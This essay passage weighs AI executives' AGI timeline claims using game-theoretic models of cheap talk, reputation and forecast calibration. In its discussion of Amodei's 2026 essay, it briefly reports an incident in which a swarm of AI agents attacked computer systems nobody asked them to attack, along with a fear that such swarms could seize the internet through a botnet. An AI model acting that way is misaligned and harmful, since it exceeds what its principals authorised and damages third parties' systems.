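The forum essay *AGI Hype* makes a version of the distraction argument. If AGI arrives, the consequences for the industry are unclear whatever policies governments have adopted. If it doesn't, policies aimed at present-day AI would limit the companies' power, while policies aimed at AGI would leave them free to profit from ordinary products. A company therefore does best to direct lawmakers' attention to AGI, and the gain is clearest when AGI is not coming. On this account, an executive's claim of a short timeline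 could even be evidence against one, with a likelihood ratio below 1, if executives can tell whether AGI is coming.

The argument relies on AGI policies being loose in practice. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have imposed binding safety rules on the most advanced models. Those three companies, at least, seem to have expected strict rules to hurt them. But a firm that already does expensive safety testing could gain from a law that makes its rivals do the same.

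Alexander thinks all three stories are clearly false. He first argues that experts with no company to promote are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. He also points to Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton. Some former employees were willing to give up money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement clause when he left OpenAI, which could have cost him $2 million in equity.

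His second argument is that the leaders were worried before they had companies. Amodei took part in a debate about the risks of superintelligence in October 2013, when he did not work in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of laboratories to avert a "catastrophic" arms race. Alexander's third argument is that the plots, if they were real, would be incredibly foolish. The first table shows one reason he could be right. A company that warns regulators in order to impress investors risks bringing on strict rules, which could hurt it.

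The first argument is good evidence that the fear of AI did not originate in marketing departments. It is much weaker evidence about dates, because people can share the fear without expecting powerful AI soon. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the combined forecast did not reach an even chance of machines outperforming humans at every task until 2047. That date was 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey, so the forecast is probably out of date by now. People can also expect rapid progress without fearing it. In late 2023 Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that most AI developers use, predicted AI "reasoning capability" within two to three years and said he had never worried about the technology.

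More recent evidence from researchers has the same limitation. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This suggests urgency, but respondents could have given that answer whether they expected trouble in 2028 or in 2045.

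A few of the warnings do mention time. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to found a non-profit that studies AI alignment, sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote in a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that many executives use milder words with the press than he hears from them. If he is right, executives understate the danger because the public is listening, contrary to all three stories. But this is one man's account of what other people said, and it is more about their fears than their forecasts.

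As the second argument holds, Amodei cannot have adopted his view in 2013 to sell Anthropic shares, but a warning he has repeated for thirteen years is as little help in predicting dates as Hassabis's slogan from 2010. There may also be a selection effect, if people with strong early convictions about AI are more likely to found AI companies.

### Two readings of one essay

Amodei's latest warning adds to his earlier ones because he has changed his mind about slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that a pause made little sense when people proposed one in 2023, because the models were then too weak to learn much from. In September 2026 he argued that companies must increase AI's capabilities more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was an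 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each leading AI company with access like an employee's, that companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluator proposal. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would include speed limits on recursive self-improvement. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had repeatedly given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission.

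A sympathetic reader sees the head of a leading company asking governments to restrain it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026) argues that the proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares. Governments would require its rivals to adopt testing and auditing that it already carries out. Karpf also doubts the evaluators would stay independent. If they were paid a fifth as much as the employees around them, they would eventually apply for jobs at the company, and if they were paid the same, the money would come from people invested in its success. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal.

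Karpf doesn't think Amodei is lying. He wrote in an earlier post, *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (2026), that industry insiders believe their own warnings, but that this is no reason for anyone else to believe them. He also concedes that nobody can read the September essay neutrally, because people who trust Amodei will see responsible leadership in it and people who don't will see salesmanship.

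In the essay, Amodei says that AI is speeding up, which should please investors, and asks for limits, which might not. Only the request could run against his interests, and even that is doubtful, because he writes that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice "commercial advantage". A limit that slows every company equally keeps the leader ahead. The request still lends his dates some support, since someone who thought powerful AI was decades away would have little reason to make it. The less the limits would hurt Anthropic, the weaker that support is.

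Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reported within two days that the heads of some of the largest AI companies were joining the call. This counts against the view that the plan simply helps Anthropic, because its rivals should then have objected. They may have thought that limits would protect all of them from smaller competitors, or they may have endorsed the idea because they lost nothing by doing so.

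### When a second expert adds nothing

Agreement among laboratory heads may be worth very little as confirmation. Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A Model of Expertise*, studied a decision-maker who consults two experts in turn on a one-dimensional question. Both experts know the true state exactly, the second hears what the first has said, and everyone knows both biases. Consulting them never reveals the whole truth. Consulting both is always better than consulting one if they are biased in opposite directions, but never better if they are biased in the same direction.

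When two experts both want the listener to aim high, the listener does no better by asking both than by asking only the less biased one. Roughly, this is because each expert would object to the other's exaggeration only if it went beyond what he wanted himself.

An expert with the opposite bias does have a motive to correct an exaggeration. On the 0-to-1 scale used earlier, where higher means sooner, suppose the true state is 0.50 and an executive with a bias of 0.30 claims 0.80. If the executive were the only speaker, listeners would learn nothing from the claim, because the bias is so large. But a sceptic with a bias of −0.05 replies that the figure is 0.45. If the truth were 0.80, the sceptic would want listeners to believe 0.75, and would prefer leaving them at 0.80 to moving them to 0.45. Listeners can therefore conclude that the executive exaggerated. They can't rely on small corrections,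 because the sceptic would also like to talk a truthful claim of 0.50 down to 0.45. In this example, a correction is convincing only if it is more than twice the size of the sceptic's own bias. Krishna and Morgan found that letting the experts rebut each other in a longer debate can sometimes bring out the whole truth.

Their result on like-minded experts depends on the experts speaking in turn. Battaglini (1999) notes in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* that two experts with similar biases can reveal everything if they report simultaneously. For example, the listener could always act on the more cautious report. If one expert tells the truth, the other then gains nothing by exaggerating, because the listener ignores the exaggerated report. For timelines, this would suggest believing the latest date that any laboratory head gives.

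Battaglini rejects equilibria of this kind because they collapse if there is even a tiny chance that an expert is mistaken. If the listener's rule is to act on the more cautious report, exaggerating does an expert no harm when the other expert is right, and it moves the listener when the other's report is too high. Each expert then has a reason to exaggerate. Laboratory heads have much more than a tiny chance of being wrong about dates, so the rule is not safe.

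The theory underestimates the value of hearing from several executives in one respect. It assumes that every expert already knows everything, so a second can help only by keeping the first honest. But Amodei, Altman and Hassabis see different models and internal data, and a second expert who has seen something new can add information even if both are biased. However, they also read the same research and one another's forecasts, and the more of their evidence they share, the less their agreement adds to it.

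### Opponents with stakes of their own

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, seems to be the opposed expert that listeners need, but he also has a commercial reason to say that his competitors are on the wrong path. He has long argued that the language models the leading laboratories rely on will not lead to human-level AI, and Alexander notes that he is not worried about the danger. Alexander also notes that LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion. LeCun founded it to pursue a different approach.

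This does not disqualify him, since the opposed expert in Krishna and Morgan's model is useful because he is biased the other way. But it means his routine dismissals of short timelines should move listeners about as little as Musk's routine promises do. A concession from him that the leading laboratories were close should move them much more.

People who call the warnings a plot may also have interests at stake. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) argues that industry insiders and political groups who want AI left unregulated have been amplifying that accusation. Johnston accepts that well-funded groups are also promoting the warnings. A listener who trusts one camp less because of its funding should treat the other the same way.

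Opponents who disagree along a single line leave a gap that experts with differently directed interests can fill. In the published version of his paper, Battaglini (2002) proved that with more than one dimension and more than one expert, full revelation is generally possible however large the conflicts of interest. Suppose listeners want to know how near powerful AI is and how dangerous it is. An executive wants them to overestimate its nearness by b but has no stake in what they believe about danger. With squared losses, his loss is

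(error about nearness − b)² + (error about danger)²

The second term is smallest when listeners are exactly right about danger, whatever the size of b, so he gains nothing by misleading them about danger and they can believe him on that subject. If a safety campaigner wants them to overestimate the danger but has no stake in what they believe about dates, they can believe the campaigner about dates.

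This method can also work when an expert is biased about both quantities. If the executive wants listeners to overestimate nearness by 3 units for every 1 unit of danger, his two biases cancel in the quantity 3 × danger − nearness, so he can report that honestly. The campaigner reports nearness, and the listener can work out danger from the two reports. The method fails only if the experts' biases lie along the same line, in the same or opposite directions, because both experts are then honest about the same quantity and the listener has one equation for two unknowns. So if LeCun and the executives differ only over how near they want AI to seem, listeners cannot learn both nearness and danger from them this way.

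Battaglini's 1999 proof assumes squared losses and two experts who know the state exactly and report at the same time. The listener must also know which way each expert is biased, but the dispute over regulation leaves that unsettled. If the executive secretly gains from fear, his claims about danger are no longer reliable. The proof also assumes that no state is impossible, whereas AI cannot arrive before today. When some states are impossible, a false report can contradict a true one, and the listener then knows someone lied but not who.

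People who know what the executives know but have different interests are hard to find in practice. Academics and campaigners usually lack access to unreleased models. Former employees had access, but their knowledge goes out of date within months. The evaluators that Amodei wants inside every company would have current knowledge. If Karpf's worry about their pay could be resolved, they would also have much less to gain from predicting any particular date.

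## Reputation: when future credibility keeps a speaker honest

The heads of AI companies repeatedly forecast powerful AI, often to the same investors, officials and journalists. In most of the models so far, the speaker talks only once, so he loses nothing later by misleading people. If he wants people to believe him next year, he still gives up nothing by making a claim, but a lie that comes to light can reduce the influence of everything he says afterward.

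### An enemy who tells the truth

In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) studied a listener who must decide whether to trust a speaker whose motives are unclear. The speaker may be a friend, who wants what the listener wants and tells the truth, or an enemy, who wants the listener to get things wrong. They meet repeatedly, with a new question each time, and the listener learns the right answer after acting. Even an enemy may tell the truth for a while, because doing so makes the listener more likely to believe a later lie.

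A small example shows when he stops. An adviser knows the answers to a minor yes-or-no question this year and a major one next year. An investor thinks yes and no are equally likely on both, and is 75% sure that the adviser is a friend. Her loss on each question is the square of the probability she gave to the wrong answer, multiplied by w for the major question. If the adviser is an enemy, he gains whatever she loses.

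Suppose she expects even enemies to tell the truth about the minor question. An enemy who lies then gains 1 at once, because she was certain of the wrong answer. But friends never lie, so he has given himself away. Next year she ignores him, gives each answer 50%, and loses w/4. If he tells the truth this year instead, he gains nothing yet, and she is still 75% sure of him. When he lies next year, she puts 75% on the wrong answer and loses 0.75² × w, or 0.5625w. Waiting is better for him if

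0.5625w > 1 + 0.25w

which means w has to be above 3.2. If the major question matters that much more than the minor one, every enemy tells the truth this year and lies next year.

If the two questions matter equally, an enemy tells the truth this year only about 23% of the time. He doesn't always lie, because then a single true answer would convince the investor that he was a friend, and he could fool her completely the next year. If she hears a true answer this year, she becomes 93% sure he is a friend, and any enemy who gave one lies to her the next year. Sobel describes this as cashing in on a reputation. Axelrod's *The rational timing of surprise* (1979) had already posed much the same problem for governments. Using a double agent or a cracked code risks revealing it, so a government has to decide whether to save it for something more important.

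Few AI executives want the public to be wrong for its own sake, so they are not enemies in this sense. They are more like the speaker in *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty* (Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti, 2022), who always wants listeners to take the same action, as a seller wants customers to buy whether or not the product is good. Listeners think he may be someone who follows a fixed, mostly truthful rule. When his reputation is very high, he is certain to lie, and they trust him anyway. Below that level he mixes truth and lies, and with rare exceptions he is more truthful when his reputation is lower. Mathevet and colleagues cite Volkswagen's emissions scandal as anecdotal support, along with a proof by other economists that such a speaker eventually loses his reputation.

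A good record on small claims is therefore weak protection against a false claim about something large. An executive could be careful and honest about product launch dates for ten years and still exaggerate the forecast used to sell the company's shares.

### Honest mistakes as cover

In Sobel's model, one false statement proves that the speaker is not a friend, because friends always know the truth. But forecasters make honest mistakes. In *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, Benabou and Laroque (1992) extended the model to insiders whose private information is noisy and whose announcements move the price of an asset. Since an honest insider is sometimes wrong, a false announcement no longer proves bad faith. They found that an opportunist can manipulate prices repeatedly without the public ever becoming certain that he is dishonest.

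Bayes' rule shows how much cover honest error provides. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that a speaker is honest. Honest speakers' forecasts are right 80% of the time. Opportunists always say "soon", and they are right 40% of the time because that is how often "soon" is true. If the listener only counts hits and misses, one forecast changes the probability of honesty as follows:

after a miss: (0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 25%

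after a hit: (0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 67%

Each miss divides the odds that a speaker is honest by three, and each hit doubles them. Over five forecasts, an opportunist typically has two hits and three misses, which lowers the probability that he is honest to 13%. That is fairly quick if forecasts fall due monthly, but not if they fall due every two or three years.

A more careful opportunist keeps his credibility longer. If he says what he really thinks half the time, he is right 60% of the time. A miss then lowers the listener's belief that he is honest from 50% to only 33%. After five forecasts with a typical record of three hits and two misses, that belief is 37%. He can also choose to be candid when lying would gain him least.

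### When being right makes a speaker look worse

Counting hits and misses ignores which forecast the speaker made. In this example, an opportunist always says "soon", while an honest forecaster says it 80% of the time when AI is near and 20% of the time when it isn't. A correct "soon" lowers the probability of honesty from 50% to 0.8 ÷ 1.8, or 44%, because opportunists are slightly more likely to say it. A wrong "soon" lowers it from 50% to 0.2 ÷ 1.2, or 17%. Saying "not soon" raises it to 100%, even if the forecast turns out wrong, because opportunists never say it.

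*Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) showed that concern for reputation can lead even a well-meaning adviser to lie. The adviser wants exactly what the listener wants, but the listener suspects that he may be a bad adviser who always pushes the same way. One of Morris's illustrations is a Cold War analyst who favoured better relations with Cuba but did not want to seem soft on communism. If the analyst says what he thinks, people will discount his advice on other subjects, so he may do more good overall by lying about Cuba. He cares about his reputation only because he wants people to listen to good advice later.

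Morris proved that if honest advisers care enough about later decisions, no adviser conveys any information now. Honest advisers say "not soon" regardless of the evidence so that they seem unbiased, and once listeners expect this, they learn nothing about AI from the phrase. Opportunists also lose their reason to say "soon", since it would harm their reputations and nobody would believe it.

Morris points out that concern for reputation silences advisers only when the current decision is relatively unimportant compared with later ones. In his model, "soon" and "not soon" start out equally likely. With 80% accuracy, a starting trust of 50% and an opportunist who cares equally about both decisions, a good adviser who sees evidence for "soon" will report it unless the later decision matters to him about twelve times as much as the present one.

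An AI executive might play down his expectations in a radio interview to protect his credibility for a hearing on new legislation. This would be one explanation for Jacob Coxon's claim that executives speak more mildly to the press than in private. It also makes it harder to judge how much credit an executive deserves for pushing a date back. Doing so is persuasive because it seems to go against his interests, but it partly serves them if it earns him trust he can use later.

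Morris's result assumes that everyone knows which way a bad adviser leans. If listeners suspect that some executives want AI to seem near and others want it to seem far, he expects speakers to cluster around moderate answers, which loses information in a different way. The problem is also less likely to arise if good advisers dislike lying.

### How soon the truth has to come out

An opportunist compares what he gains from a lie today with what he expects to lose when it comes to light. Reputation keeps him honest if

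gain from lying < chance of exposure × (yearly discount factor)^years × value of reputation

The discount factor is how much the speaker values something a year away compared with having it now. Suppose a lie gains him 1, his reputation is worth 5, the chance of exposure is 0.6 and the discount factor is 0.9. For a claim that falls due in 2 years, the expected loss is 0.6 × 0.9² × 5 = 2.43, so he tells the truth. For one that falls due in 15 years, it is 0.6 × 0.9¹⁵ × 5 = 0.62, so he lies. The expected loss equals the gain when the claim falls due in a little over ten years.

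On this measure, reputation appears to discipline the boldest forecasts well. Musk wrote in August 2026 that AI would outdo people at everything digital by the end of 2027, which was sixteen months away. OpenAI's target of March 2028 was eighteen months away when the company repeated it that September. But the calculation overstates this discipline, because honest forecasters miss too. If an honest forecast would have had a 20% chance of looking just as bad, lying raises the probability of looking bad by only 0.4, and the expected loss on a two-year claim falls from 2.43 to 1.62.

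The value of 5 is an assumption here. *Persuasion for the Long-Run* (Best and Quigley, 2016) instead derives the value of credibility from the future business it brings. In its example, a construction firm asks a series of mayors to approve projects. A third of the projects are good, and only the firm knows which. Each approval is worth 1 to the firm, while a mayor gains 1 from a good project and loses 1 from a bad one. If there were only one project, the firm would recommend it whether or not it was good, so the mayor would refuse.

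With a long series, mayors can follow the firm's advice until it recommends a bad project, and ignore it forever afterward. Lying gains the firm 1 immediately but costs it an average of 1/3 in every later term. With a discount factor of δ per term, honesty pays if

δ ÷ 3(1 − δ) > 1

which requires δ to be above 0.75. At 0.9 the future business is worth 3, and the firm tells the truth. Each mayor has to be able to see what the firm's earlier recommendations led to, so the arrangement needs a public record of outcomes as well as of claims.

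More surprisingly, Best and Quigley find that the firm can't earn more on average by lying occasionally. It will mix truth and lies only if it is indifferent between them, so the loss of trust after each lie must cancel what the lie gained. Some lying can still persist in a cycle where listeners catch a lie, ignore the firm for a time and then start listening again, but both sides are worse off than under steady honesty.

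The firm can do better if mayors think it may be a type that follows a fixed rule. Applied to these numbers, the result that Mathevet and colleagues use implies that a very patient firm could earn close to 2/3 per project, twice what honesty earns. It would recommend every good project and nearly half the bad ones, which leaves mayors just confident enough to approve. An executive who did the same with timelines would always say "soon" when it was true and about half the time when it was false. His claim would have a likelihood ratio of about 2, even with his reputation intact.

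The threat to stop listening may not be credible either. Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, compare it to a parent's warning that one lie will end all trust. When the child does lie, both would rather start again than stop talking. They prove that if the two sides can renegotiate, the listener can't get close to the best outcome that the threat would otherwise secure. A compromise can survive, such as one where the listener knows that the speaker exaggerates somewhat but acts as though he believed him. Investors are in the parent's position, because if they refused ever to listen again to the head of a leading laboratory, they would also lose the accurate information he has.

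In other models too, speakers can recover lost trust. Pei (2020), in *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost*, constructs equilibria in which a speaker exploits his reputation and later rebuilds it, because listeners are unsure how much he dislikes lying. An executive who expects to rebuild his reputation after a missed forecast fears losing less than its full value.

### Why timelines are a hard case

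In these models, each round brings a new, unrelated question, so listeners see many separate results. Executives' timeline claims mostly concern a single event. Someone who predicts AGI for 2028 in ten interviews has made one forecast, and listeners learn nothing about its accuracy from the repetition. Interim goals give listeners something to check sooner, although when OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an AI research intern, it was relying on its own judgment. AGI also matters more than anything an executive is likely to forecast before it, and a patient opportunist in Sobel's model would wait for a question that important before lying.

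Vague definitions lower the chance that an exaggeration will be exposed. If that chance drops from 0.6 to 0.3 because people can't agree whether a system counts as AGI, concern for reputation deters exaggeration only in claims that fall due within about four years. In the experiment reported in *The Way People Lie in Markets* (Tergiman and Villeval, 2020), experts made announcements to investors, who could detect some lies afterward but not others. When the experts had reputations to protect, they told fewer detectable lies but just as many deniable ones. An executive worried about his reputation may likewise exaggerate but leave his terms undefined. So a dated claim about a specific, measurable ability deserves more weight than a vague one, whoever makes it.

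Executives may also leave before their forecasts fall due. Suppose an executive has a 10% chance of leaving each year, and his reputation is of no use to him afterward. The discount factor then falls from 0.9 to 0.81, and reputation can keep him honest only about forecasts up to five years ahead, rather than ten. Some executives keep their audience after they leave, though. Hassabis's forecast in October 2026 made headlines two months after he stepped down as chief executive.

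The gain from a funding round can outweigh the expected loss of reputation. If a reputation is worth 5 and the chance of exposure is 0.6, the expected loss is at most 3, even if the truth comes out the next day. An executive who gains more than 3 from a successful share sale will lie at any horizon. Reputation would restrain him better if he expected to raise money from the same people every year, as the firm in Best and Quigley's example expects to need another mayor. A company short of cash may not be able to plan for later rounds, because it won't reach them without this year's money.

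A reputation can also lose its value if the forecast comes true. Once powerful AI exists, people may need an executive's opinion about what AI will do next less than they did before, and a company that owns such a system may not need to persuade investors. This weakens the reward for correctly predicting that powerful AI will arrive soon more than it weakens the penalty for a false prediction, because listeners discover the error when powerful AI has not arrived and executives still need to be believed.

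Reputation does least to restrain people who falsely say that AI is far off. If a reputation is worth 5 before powerful AI arrives and only 1 afterward, somebody who knows that it is two years away but says "decades" faces an expected loss of 0.6 × 0.9² × 1, or 0.49. The expected loss for falsely claiming that it will arrive within two years is 2.43. An executive trying to keep regulators away, or a rival trying to discourage investment in the leading laboratories, could therefore falsely say "decades" with little risk to his reputation.

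## What a forecasting record can prove

Reputation restrains a speaker only if listeners can tell a good record from a bad one, which is hard with forecasts. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain and the day stays dry, she wasn't necessarily wrong, because 70% allows for some dry days. Statisticians therefore look at many forecasts together. A forecaster is *calibrated* if events happen about as often as she says they will. For example, it should rain on about 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain.

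### Ten days of rain forecasts

Jain and Perchet (2026), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, study a listener who uses calibration as a pass-or-fail test. He groups past forecasts by the probability given and compares each probability with how often the event then happened. For a yes-or-no event, and leaving out a constant factor, the error is

calibration error = sum over each probability p of (share of forecasts that said p) × |how often the event followed p − p|

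The speaker passes if the error is within a tolerance that the listener chose in advance.

In the example, each day has an 80% chance of having the same weather as the day before. It rains on the first of ten days, stays dry for the next five, and rains for the last four. The table shows how three forecasters do with a tolerance of 0.1.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | What happened | Error | Result |
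|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 80% on five days, 20% on five | Rain on 4 of 5, then 1 of 5 | 0 | Pass |
| Blurred | 60% on five days, 40% on five | Rain on 3 of 5, then 2 of 5 | 0 | Pass |
| Extreme | 100% on five days, 0% on five | Rain on 4 of 5, then 1 of 5 | 0.2 | Fail |

Passing the calibration test does not make a forecaster useful. Another common score averages the squared gap between forecast and outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0, so lower is better. The truthful forecaster scores 0.16, the extreme one 0.20 and the blurred one 0.24. The extreme forecaster fails the calibration test but scores better than the blurred one, who passes it. A listener who worked out that her "100%" meant 80% could recover everything the truthful forecaster knew, but nobody could recover it from the blurred forecasts.

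Such a correction, like adding two years to every executive's date, works only if the speaker doesn't react to it. In *Learning from Experts*, a survey of research on expert advice, Valsecchi (2018) observes that statistical methods for using expert opinion usually assume honest reports, while game theory assumes that experts choose their words strategically.

### Calibrated and still misleading

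A speaker who knows the true probabilities can benefit from giving forecasts that are calibrated but not fully informative. Suppose a company regularly tells an investor how likely its next model is to reach some performance target. The true chance is 80% half the time and 20% the other half. The investor invests only if the chance is at least 60%, so honest forecasts would bring in money half the time.

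The company can do better by saying "60%" whenever the true chance is 80%, and also in half of the cases where it is 20%. Those forecasts come true exactly as often as they should:

(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2) ÷ 0.75 = 60%

In the remaining quarter of cases, the company says "20%", which is also accurate. The investor now pays in three cases out of four instead of two, and no calibration test will catch the company. A forecast of "60%" has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, the same as the washing-machine salesman's warning, while an honest "80%" would have had a ratio of 4.

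Jain and Perchet prove that the only freedom a calibrated speaker has in the long run is to merge cases in this way, which can't make the average wrong. They also show that merging lets him do as well as he could by committing to a rule in advance, like the think tank that would gain from binding itself to a slightly unreliable recommendation. Their proof assumes that the listener believes any speaker who is currently passing the calibration test, and that failing it brings a very large penalty.

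A listener who follows calibrated forecasts does at least as well in the long run as he would by making the same choice every time. But this can be a weak guarantee. Suppose investing gains 4 when a target is met and loses 6 when it isn't. The investor would earn an average of 1 per decision with honest forecasts, but with the merged forecasts he earns 0, the same as if he never invested.

A forecaster can also be calibrated without knowing anything. It rained on five of the ten days in the example, so somebody who said "50%" every morning would have passed with no error. He would have needed to know how often it rains, but in 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster can manage without knowing that. If he followed a predictable rule, an opponent who controlled the weather could defeat him by making it rain whenever he gave a chance below 50% and keeping it dry otherwise.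 He can prevent this by choosing at random between neighbouring numbers, such as 49% and 51%, and adjusting them according to which of his earlier forecasts were too high or too low. Over enough days he will look calibrated whatever the weather does. In Jain and Perchet's analysis, the advantage of knowing the probabilities is that the speaker can profit more from blending them.

### A handful of predictions

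Even an honest expert will often fail a calibration test if her record is short. If she makes a single forecast of 80%, the observed frequency will be either 100% or 0%, so she will be off by at least 20 percentage points. If she gives five unrelated events an 80% chance each and the test allows an error of 10 points, she passes only if exactly four of them happen, which has a probability of 41%. With a hundred such forecasts, she passes about 99% of the time.

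AI executives have made nowhere near a hundred such forecasts. Most of them also give dates without probabilities, so their calibration can't be measured. Amodei made a rare exception in March 2025, in an interview published as the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). He was 70 or 80 percent confident that AI would match Nobel Prize winners across many fields in two, three or "maybe four years". That forecast will supply one data point when the four years end in March 2029.

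Ten such forecasts would also provide less evidence of skill than ten daily weather forecasts. AI's progress in coding, mathematics and research depends on many of the same models, so forecasts about all three tend to come true or fail together. The long-run results also depend on the assumption that the process being forecast keeps the same statistical properties. An executive's record from a period when AI was improving at one speed may be a poor guide to his judgement once AI is speeding up its own development.

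### Wanting to look like an expert

People judge forecasters on short records anyway, and forecasters know it. The advisers in Morris's model of political correctness want to seem unbiased. A forecaster may instead want to seem well informed, which distorts what he says in a different way.

In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) consider an expert whose only aim is to look accurate. She sees some private evidence and makes a forecast, which an evaluator later compares with what happened. Her forecast is often dishonest, even though it will be checked.

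Suppose listeners think there is a 20% chance that AGI will arrive by 2030. The expert's evidence points the right way 70% of the time, and she doesn't know whether she is better or worse than the average expert. If her evidence points to AGI by 2030, Bayes' rule raises the probability to

(0.2 × 0.7) ÷ (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 37%

The expert says "not by 2030" because that is still more likely to prove right. She would say the same if her evidence pointed the other way, so listeners learn nothing from her forecast. In this version of the model, experts with 70% accuracy are honest only if the audience's starting probability is between 30% and 70%.

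With finer-grained evidence, full honesty is possible only in a few special cases. In the paper's main examples, experts move their forecasts toward what the audience already expects, because an extreme forecast seems more likely to come from bad information. Consulting several experts doesn't remove the problem if each has independent evidence and cares about reputation in this way.

Experts who know how good they are may instead have an incentive to exaggerate. Better experts have more extreme beliefs because they have more reason to depart from the common view. If listeners expect an expert to state her best estimate, she can therefore look more able by exaggerating it. This may describe some AI lab heads, who have good reason to think they can forecast better than their audience.

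An executive's wish to look sensible can thus conflict with his wish to sell. In 2015, wanting to look sensible would have led him to give later dates, closer to what most people then believed. It no longer reliably has that effect, because his audience's beliefs have changed. When Hassabis shortened his forecast in 2026, he may have been responding to what he saw in the laboratory, or he may have become freer to say what he already thought, and we can't tell which from the change in his forecast alone.

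### Rewarding the bolder of two speakers

*Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In the paper, a judge must choose between two speakers, an expert who knows the truth and a quack who knows nothing. She can't tell which is which, but she has some rough information of her own that rules out certain answers. Each speaker wants only to be chosen.

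Suppose the possible answers lie on a scale from −1 to 1, all equally likely, and the judge's own information can be wrong by up to 0.5. A quack's guess will be compatible with her information half the time if he guesses 0, but only a quarter of the time if he guesses −1 or 1. If the judge tosses a coin when both speakers sound plausible, quacks therefore prefer answers near the middle.

The judge can prevent this by favouring the more extreme speaker when she can't rule either out. In this example, she would choose a speaker at the end of the scale in 83% of such cases, and one at the midpoint in 42%. Every guess then gives the quack the same 21% chance of winning, so he gains nothing by making a safe guess, and his guesses have the same spread as the truth. The expert does best by being honest, since the truth is always compatible with what the judge knows. The judge picks the expert 79%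 of the time, and Hörner and Onuchic prove that no other rule or form of debate would do better.

The judge loses nothing by favouring the bolder speaker, because when both answers are possible, each speaker is equally likely to be the expert. The two results differ because only one model lets her do this. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, the speaker's reward is the evaluator's opinion of his ability, so two speakers who seem equally able must get the same reward, whereas in Hörner and Onuchic's, the reward is being chosen, and the judge can favour one of two speakers she rates equally. If she tosses a coin instead, speakers again have an incentive to give safe answers.

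An investor deciding which laboratory to fund is more like this judge than a newspaper reader is, because the reader only forms an opinion. But the argument gives no reason to believe whoever names the earliest date. "Extreme" here means less likely to fit what the judge already knows, so a very late forecast can also be extreme. The argument also assumes that the speakers have no stake in the answer itself. If investors rewarded early dates and ignored late ones, or if executives gained from early dates for other reasons, the balance that keeps the expert honest would no longer hold.

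### Claims that have fallen due

The table lists five dated claims from AI executives whose deadlines have passed.

| Speaker and date | Claim | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, April 2024 | AI "smarter than any one human" | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Altman, January 2025 | First AI agents may join the workforce | End of 2025 | Disputed |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writing 90% of code | September 2025 | Missed on most readings |
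| Amodei, March 2025 | AI may be writing essentially all code | March 2026 | Missed across the industry, disputed at Anthropic |
| Altman, October 2025 | An intern-level AI research assistant | September 2026 | Met, according to OpenAI |

Musk's claim is the easiest to grade. The journalist Chris Morris (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, quotes him as expecting this "probably around the end of next year". BusinessLIVE (2024) reports that he also said "probably next year, within two years" in the same interview, which would extend the deadline to April 2026. In August 2026 he promised that AI would be superhuman at everything digital by the end of 2027, which suggests that it had not yet overtaken every human and that he had missed both dates.

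Almost 29 months passed between those two forecasts, and the predicted date moved back by 24 months. His longer-range forecast has moved just as steadily. In April 2024 he thought AI would exceed all humans combined in five years, and in July 2026 he again put this about five years away, as Népszava's *Elon Musk* (2026) reports. Someone who always predicts an event "by the end of next year" will be right once, in the year before it happens. So if Musk's new forecast comes true, it will be weaker evidence of his foresight than it seems.

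People may also disagree about whether a forecast has come true. The Free Press Journal's *AI Will Do Anything Digital At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End* (2026) took the August claim to cover coding, research, writing, legal work and design. A critic who reads "anything" literally could call the claim false if people were still better at a single digital task. Marcus also complains that Musk's errors always favor his share price. Honest mistakes would more often fall on both sides, although a sincere optimist's errors would lean the same way as a salesman's.

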